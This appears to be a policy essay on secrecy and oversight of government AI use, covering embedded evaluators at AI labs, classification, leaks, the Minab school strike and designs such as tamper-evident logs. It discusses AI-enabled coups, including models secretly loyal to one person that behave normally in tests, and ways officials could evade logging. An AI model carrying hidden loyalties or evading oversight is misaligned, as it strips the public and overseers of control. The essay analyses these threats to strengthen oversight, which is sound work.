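In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, desks in its offices and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information and decides which information falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

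The first major report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December to give it the full report, but accepted that withholding the report made METR's work harder to verify (White, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026).

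OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these terms.

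Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week assessment pilot with OpenAI, which approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It cannot publish results about such models, but it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

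OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. The terms are already better than in June, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve a report on its GPT-5.6 Sol model before METR (2026) could publish it.

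None of these agreements is designed to reveal government misuse. An evaluator might discover that a model hides its intentions or gets around its safeguards. But the evaluator would need an agency's logs to learn that the agency was using the model to watch journalists, and the company itself might not have those logs if the model ran on a classified network.

### Which terms would survive classification?

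If the government classified the research, a company could no longer decide alone whom to let in.

| Term | Now | If the work were classified |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The company chooses its evaluators. | An agency would also have to clear each person and agree that they needed the information. |
| Publication | The company can remove confidential material, within agreed limits. | Officials would review reports first and could remove conclusions as well as evidence. |
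| Explaining gaps | Evaluators can state publicly that redactions affected their conclusions. | Officials could block the statement if it would itself reveal a secret. |
| Full findings | OpenAI's safety committee receives Transluce's complete version. | Only members with clearances and permission could read it. |

The clearance rule would exclude most evaluators who are not American citizens. This could be a particular problem for Apollo, which began in London. An agency could also remove a troublesome evaluator by revoking their clearance, and courts would rarely review that decision.

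The right to say that redactions mattered would be the most useful one for evaluators to keep. They could tell the public that classified evidence had changed their conclusion without describing the evidence. Officials would probably have to agree to this in advance, because evaluators would struggle to win the right once officials had objected to a report. Evaluators would also need permission to take their full findings to the congressional intelligence committees. If members of Congress were willing to demand the report, classified work could in that respect receive better scrutiny than Anthropic allowed the British committee.

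JASON, a group made up mostly of academic scientists with security clearances, has advised the government on secret military problems since 1960 and published some unclassified reports. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract that supported the group, which survived because the National Nuclear Security Administration took over its support. Evaluators of secret AI systems would be less vulnerable if no single agency could cut off their funding and access. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

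### Leaks as a last resort

When official channels fail to expose misuse, the public usually learns of it only if someone breaks the rules. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The oversight board then studied the programme and concluded in January 2014 that it lacked a proper legal basis. The board also found no counterterrorism investigation in which the records had made a concrete difference. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection unlawful and Congress ended it.

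That leak worked, but it came almost 12 years after the collection began. Press reports can also come late because editors hold them back. *The New York Times* delayed its 2005 story about warrantless surveillance for about a year after officials warned that publishing it would harm national security.

Leakers also decide for themselves what the public needs to know. Snowden took documents about far more than the phone records programme, including many about spying on foreign targets, and American officials said that adversaries changed their methods as a result. He ended up in Russia, facing charges under the Espionage Act. A less careful leaker could do more damage by exposing a secret AI system. An error rate or a list of prohibited targets might be enough to prove misuse, but posting the model weights would give the system to every government and criminal group able to run it.

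Employees of AI companies have sometimes exposed military work at less risk to themselves. In 2018 Google staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and details reached the press. Thousands signed a protest letter, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Much of the debate took place on internal company forums, which employees could not have used if the information had been classified.

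AI could also reduce the number of people who could leak. If models read the messages, a surveillance programme that once needed hundreds of analysts might need only a few engineers and supervisors, and officials could more easily find out which of them had leaked.

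## Would secrecy remove oversight of how the executive uses AI?

Secrecy would remove most public oversight of how the executive branch uses AI, and the remaining overseers would depend heavily on the officials they were supposed to check. Some researchers fear that a small group could use secret AI systems to gain power before anyone outside noticed. The danger comes mostly from secret use, because officials could hide what they do with a model even if its design were fully public.

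### The argument

Two works from 2025 supply most of the argument. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, examines how AI makes it harder to hold the executive branch to account for its national security decisions. Neither work makes the whole argument, but together they support these steps:

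1. The executive branch can make its work with frontier AI secret. Deeks starts from the fact that officials already classify a great deal of national security work.
2. Secrecy keeps overseers from learning how officials use AI, and the difficulty of understanding AI systems makes this worse. This is Deeks's main claim.
3. AI lets fewer people carry out large operations, so fewer people can refuse to take part or tell the public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this claim about coups.
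4. A small group could therefore use secret AI to concentrate power unseen.

The conclusion follows only if the first three statements are true of the same system at the same time. For example, the first two would be true of a secret chatbot that summarised memos, but that chatbot would not threaten anyone.

### Secret research is harder to arrange than secret use

The government would struggle to hide a whole frontier AI project. The project would use too much electricity to escape notice, and it would lose many foreign researchers who could not get clearances. AI companies also have customers, who would notice if new models stopped appearing. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so outside researchers could soon study a model about as capable as the secret one and work out what officials might be able to do with theirs.

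These objections are less persuasive against partial secrecy. A company could keep selling its current models while giving the government a better, unreleased one. Customers would see nothing unusual, since companies already use new models internally for months before selling them. A lead of a few months might be enough for a single decisive operation, such as breaking into the communications of every member of Congress.

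Using AI in secret requires much less than developing it in secret. In a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) writes that national security agencies are racing to adopt AI and do most of their work in classified settings. An agency can run a commercial model on a classified network, as Los Alamos does with one of OpenAI's, while the company still employs foreigners and sells its models to other customers. The agency doesn't need the enormous data centre used to train the model. Open-weight models would make secret use even easier, because officials could download one and run it without the developer knowing. Officials can also lawfully classify their prompts and the model's outputs.

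The first premise is therefore doubtful for research but clearly true for use.

### What overseers with clearances can see

The main objection to the second premise is that members of Congress, inspectors general and some judges can still see classified information. However, officials can narrow briefings, the president can fire inspectors general, and the government can use the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence from the courts.

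Deeks adds that AI can hinder oversight even when officials cooperate. In a podcast about the book, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) discuss her image of one black box inside another. The outer box is the usual secrecy of national security work, and the inner one is the AI system, which even its users may not understand. Suppose a senator learns that a model ranks foreign suspects by how dangerous they are. She could ask a human analyst to explain such a ranking, but the officials who brief her about the model may not know why it ranked one man above another.

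AI can sometimes be easier to examine than a person. An auditor can give a model the same file again, change only the suspect's religion, and see whether the ranking changes. Nobody can do that with an analyst, who may also be lying or mistaken about their own reasons. But the auditor needs the right version of the model, the data it used and a record of what it produced, and the agency controls all of these. Secrecy makes AI harder to examine mainly by keeping out the specialists who could examine it.

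Under secrecy, the public would learn very little, and most of the people officials did tell would be unable to judge the system for themselves. The second premise is accurate in that sense, but it is too strong if it means that no overseer would learn anything.

### Would fewer people be able to object?

People who want to seize power illegally normally need soldiers, police and civil servants to help them, and some of those people refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think advanced AI could weaken this check in three ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obeyed only the leader. Someone who controlled an AI project could build models that were secretly loyal to them, behaved normally in tests and later acted on their behalf. Or a few officials could have exclusive access to a system far better than any other at hacking, military planning or persuasion.

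No government could run a country this way today. Even in the most heavily automated American war so far, thousands of people collected intelligence and studied satellite photographs, and several of them talked to reporters. The third premise is therefore mostly a forecast, though a plausible one. The check can weaken even if an agency replaces only some of its staff, because an agency that needs only ten analysts can choose the ten most likely to stay silent.

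AI systems might also refuse. Developers already train their models to turn down some harmful requests, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want models to refuse to help with a coup too. A model that reliably refused could be harder to corrupt than an army, because every copy would refuse. But whoever holds the weights can retrain the model, and a government can change suppliers. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government planned to replace Claude with "a more compliant rival" (Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*).

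Secret research makes the possibility of hidden loyalties in AI models more worrying. Outside evaluators might find a hidden loyalty if they could examine a model and how its developer trained it, but they could not if officials denied them access to both. Secrecy would also stop other companies and agencies from obtaining a system strong enough to resist the secret one.

### How much power could grow unseen?

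Officials could prepare for a coup in secret, although the coup itself cannot stay secret for long because the new rulers have to give orders that other people recognise. During the preparations, officials might use AI to spy on judges, find embarrassing facts about political opponents or identify which generals would resist. The NSA hid its warrantless surveillance and its collection of Americans' phone records for years, and both programmes needed far more people than an AI version might.

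But those programmes were secret and at least partly unlawful, and nobody used them to overthrow the government. Even if all three premises were true, the president would have to want to seize power, and would still face elections, state governments and an army with its own loyalties. The argument shows that secret AI could make a takeover easier, but not how likely one is. It applies with more certainty to smaller abuses, such as watching journalists or hiding a fatal mistake.

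### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Iranian officials give higher figures. The building was inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of the base, but Iran had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade earlier.

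The military was using Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, radar and human intelligence, suggests possible targets and helps staff choose weapons. It also uses language models such as Claude to scan and summarise documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days.

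Anyone could use Claude, and the Pentagon had talked openly about its Maven software for years, so the case is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about the secret use of well-known technology.

**What became public, and how late.** Most of the important facts came from reporters and unnamed officials:

- By 4 March, the press had reported that Central Command, which ran the war, used Claude for intelligence assessments and to identify targets.
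- On 5 March, Reuters reported that an early military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible for the school strike. The military elevated the investigation after such reports, according to Stewart and Ali (2026).
- Within about two weeks, researchers at Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting next to the school. ProPublica pointed out that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.
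- In June, the government disclosed that it had used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in strikes on Iran. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, reported that it did so in a lawsuit, while defending a data centre of Musk's.
- In July, an official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people choosing targets did not know.
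- Also by July, CNN had reported that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", according to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

The disclosure about Grok is unusual because it came from the government. Officials revealed a wartime use of AI when doing so helped their argument, which suggests they did not think the fact alone was too dangerous to publish.

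**What the Pentagon withheld.** An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted an investigation report in April. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (*Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). He also promised Congress transparency. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reported that the findings would not appear until after the midterm elections. They had still not appeared on 26 November, more than three weeks after the election. By comparison, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

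Members of Congress with the right clearances received little more information than the public. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about the use of AI in the strikes. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators, including Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Their letter asked for the complete report for Congress and an unclassified version for the public (U.S. Senate, 2026). Mike Rounds, a Republican on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information.

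The restrictions applied even within the military. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, though the findings might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. They also said the Pentagon had begun restricting basic planning details under classification powers meant for highly sensitive secrets. Wes Bryant, who used to run the Pentagon's assessments of civilian harm, said his few remaining colleagues could not see the preliminary results, according to Reader Supported News' *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing*.

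The Pentagon has some grounds for delay and secrecy, but they don't explain why it could not publish a short account of the facts it had already established. One official told CNN that the delay came from having to investigate failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes, which could well be true. A commander in the middle of a war also has good reason to hide how he chooses targets.

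No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the Iranian school that was struck. Albergotti's sources said the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed or failed to record the school. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) also blamed a common human error. AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have turned up the school. Central Command seems to partly agree, since by September it was using more AI to check its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

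AI could still have contributed without choosing the target. O'Connor cites media reports that blamed the strike partly on over-reliance on AI. If Maven let commanders hit 1,000 targets in a day, they may have wanted that many, and had less time to check an old list. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that many such deaths come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors. This is plausible, but an outsider would need Maven's records to test it. Those records might show whether the system displayed the warnings, whether a model summarised the file on the compound, and how long anyone spent reviewing it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hegseth's office referred a question about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment.

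The companies could not settle the matter either. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November the company was promoting its attention to civilian protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). If that was true, secrecy had kept even the model's developer from learning how the military used it.

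Minab therefore partly supports the second premise. Within a week, the public learned who had probably fired the missile, because a missile leaves wreckage and people film it. Nine months later, the public still did not know what the software had done. An AI system that chose people for surveillance would leave no wreckage. The case also counts against the third premise for now, because the public learned so much from officials who were willing to talk.

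### The dangers of openness

Openness also has dangers. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would give it to criminals and to foreign dictatorships that lack the courts, elections and inspectors that restrain an American president. This gives people who fear concentrated power a reason to want weights closely guarded, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour strong security for model weights.

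Private secrecy can also hide an abuse of power, and ending official secrecy would not prevent that. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state, because a chief executive might be able to give a model a hidden loyalty before any government used it. A classified government project that reported to Congress could receive more scrutiny than a private laboratory that answered only to its board.

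Overseers can often check how officials use an AI system without seeing its weights or training methods, but they would need some access to both to search the system for hidden loyalties.

### Designs that combine secrecy with scrutiny

Several designs would let the government keep dangerous information secret while someone outside the chain of command checked how officials used AI.

| Design | What it would catch | What it would miss |
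|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers with clearances | Poor testing, high error rates and some hidden behaviour | Programmes that nobody tells them about |
| Shared control of a central project | Misuse by one person or agency | Misuse that all the controllers support |
| Tamper-evident logs | Later attempts to delete or change the record | Use of a copy that keeps no log |
| Fixed declassification dates | Abuses that officials hoped to hide for good | Harm done before the date |
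| Published rules with secret tests | Policies that are unlawful or unfair on their face | Officials who break the rules in secret |

**Independent reviewers** could work inside agencies, much as METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, if the agency could not cut their funding or revoke their clearances over an unwelcome report. In the Minab case, reviewers with access to Maven could have told Congress whether the system was involved, without publishing anything about how it worked.

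**Shared control** would require several people or institutions to agree before anyone could use a system for certain purposes. For example, each could hold part of a digital key needed to remove a model's safeguards. This would do little to restrain a president who could fire all the key holders. Congress could not easily hold a key, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber veto an executive decision. A company or an allied government could hold a key, but officials would resist giving either a veto over military operations. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise against a single central project unless other dangers make it necessary. They would rather have several developers, and give several institutions access to the best systems, so that no group has a decisive advantage.

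**Tamper-evident logs** would make the other checks more reliable. They could work like this:

1. The system records each use, including who made the request, which version of the model answered, what it produced and what the official did next.
2. A program turns each record into a short code called a hash. Changing even one letter of the record would produce a different hash.
3. The program includes the previous hash when it calculates the next one, so the records form a chain.
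4. Every day, the agency gives the latest hash to an outside body, such as a court or a congressional committee.
5. If an inspector later opens the log, they recalculate the hashes. If anyone has changed or deleted an old record, the result will not match the hash that the outside body holds.

The outside body learns nothing about the operations, because nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash. But the method only proves that nobody altered a record after the agency handed over the hash. An official could still enter a false reason for a search when creating the record. Someone also has to read the log, which could contain millions of entries.

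**Declassification dates** would need to come much sooner than the usual ten years. Congress could require an unclassified account of any strike that killed many civilians within a set period, such as 90 days, unless the president personally gave Congress reasons for a delay. A statutory deadline would be stronger than a promise like Admiral Cooper's. A 90-day deadline would have given voters the main findings about Minab five months before the election, though it would not have saved anyone there.

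Published rules would help whistleblowers as well as the public, because the protected route to Congress covers violations of law but not disagreements about policy. Suppose a public law barred agencies from putting an American under surveillance on a model's recommendation unless a named analyst had checked the evidence. An employee who saw officials skip that check could then report it to Congress as a violation. Tests of the model's accuracy could remain secret so that terrorists could not learn how to evade it.

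Logs, independent reviewers and published rules would probably be the most useful combination. Reviewers would have records they could trust and a clear standard for judging those records, and an agency could adopt all three measures without revealing its targets or a model's weights. The few most dangerous uses could also require shared control.

All of these designs would fail against officials who secretly ran a second copy of a model on separate computers with a small, loyal staff. Overseers might detect a large operation by comparing the chips an agency had bought with the work in its logs, but they would still need an insider to report a small one.
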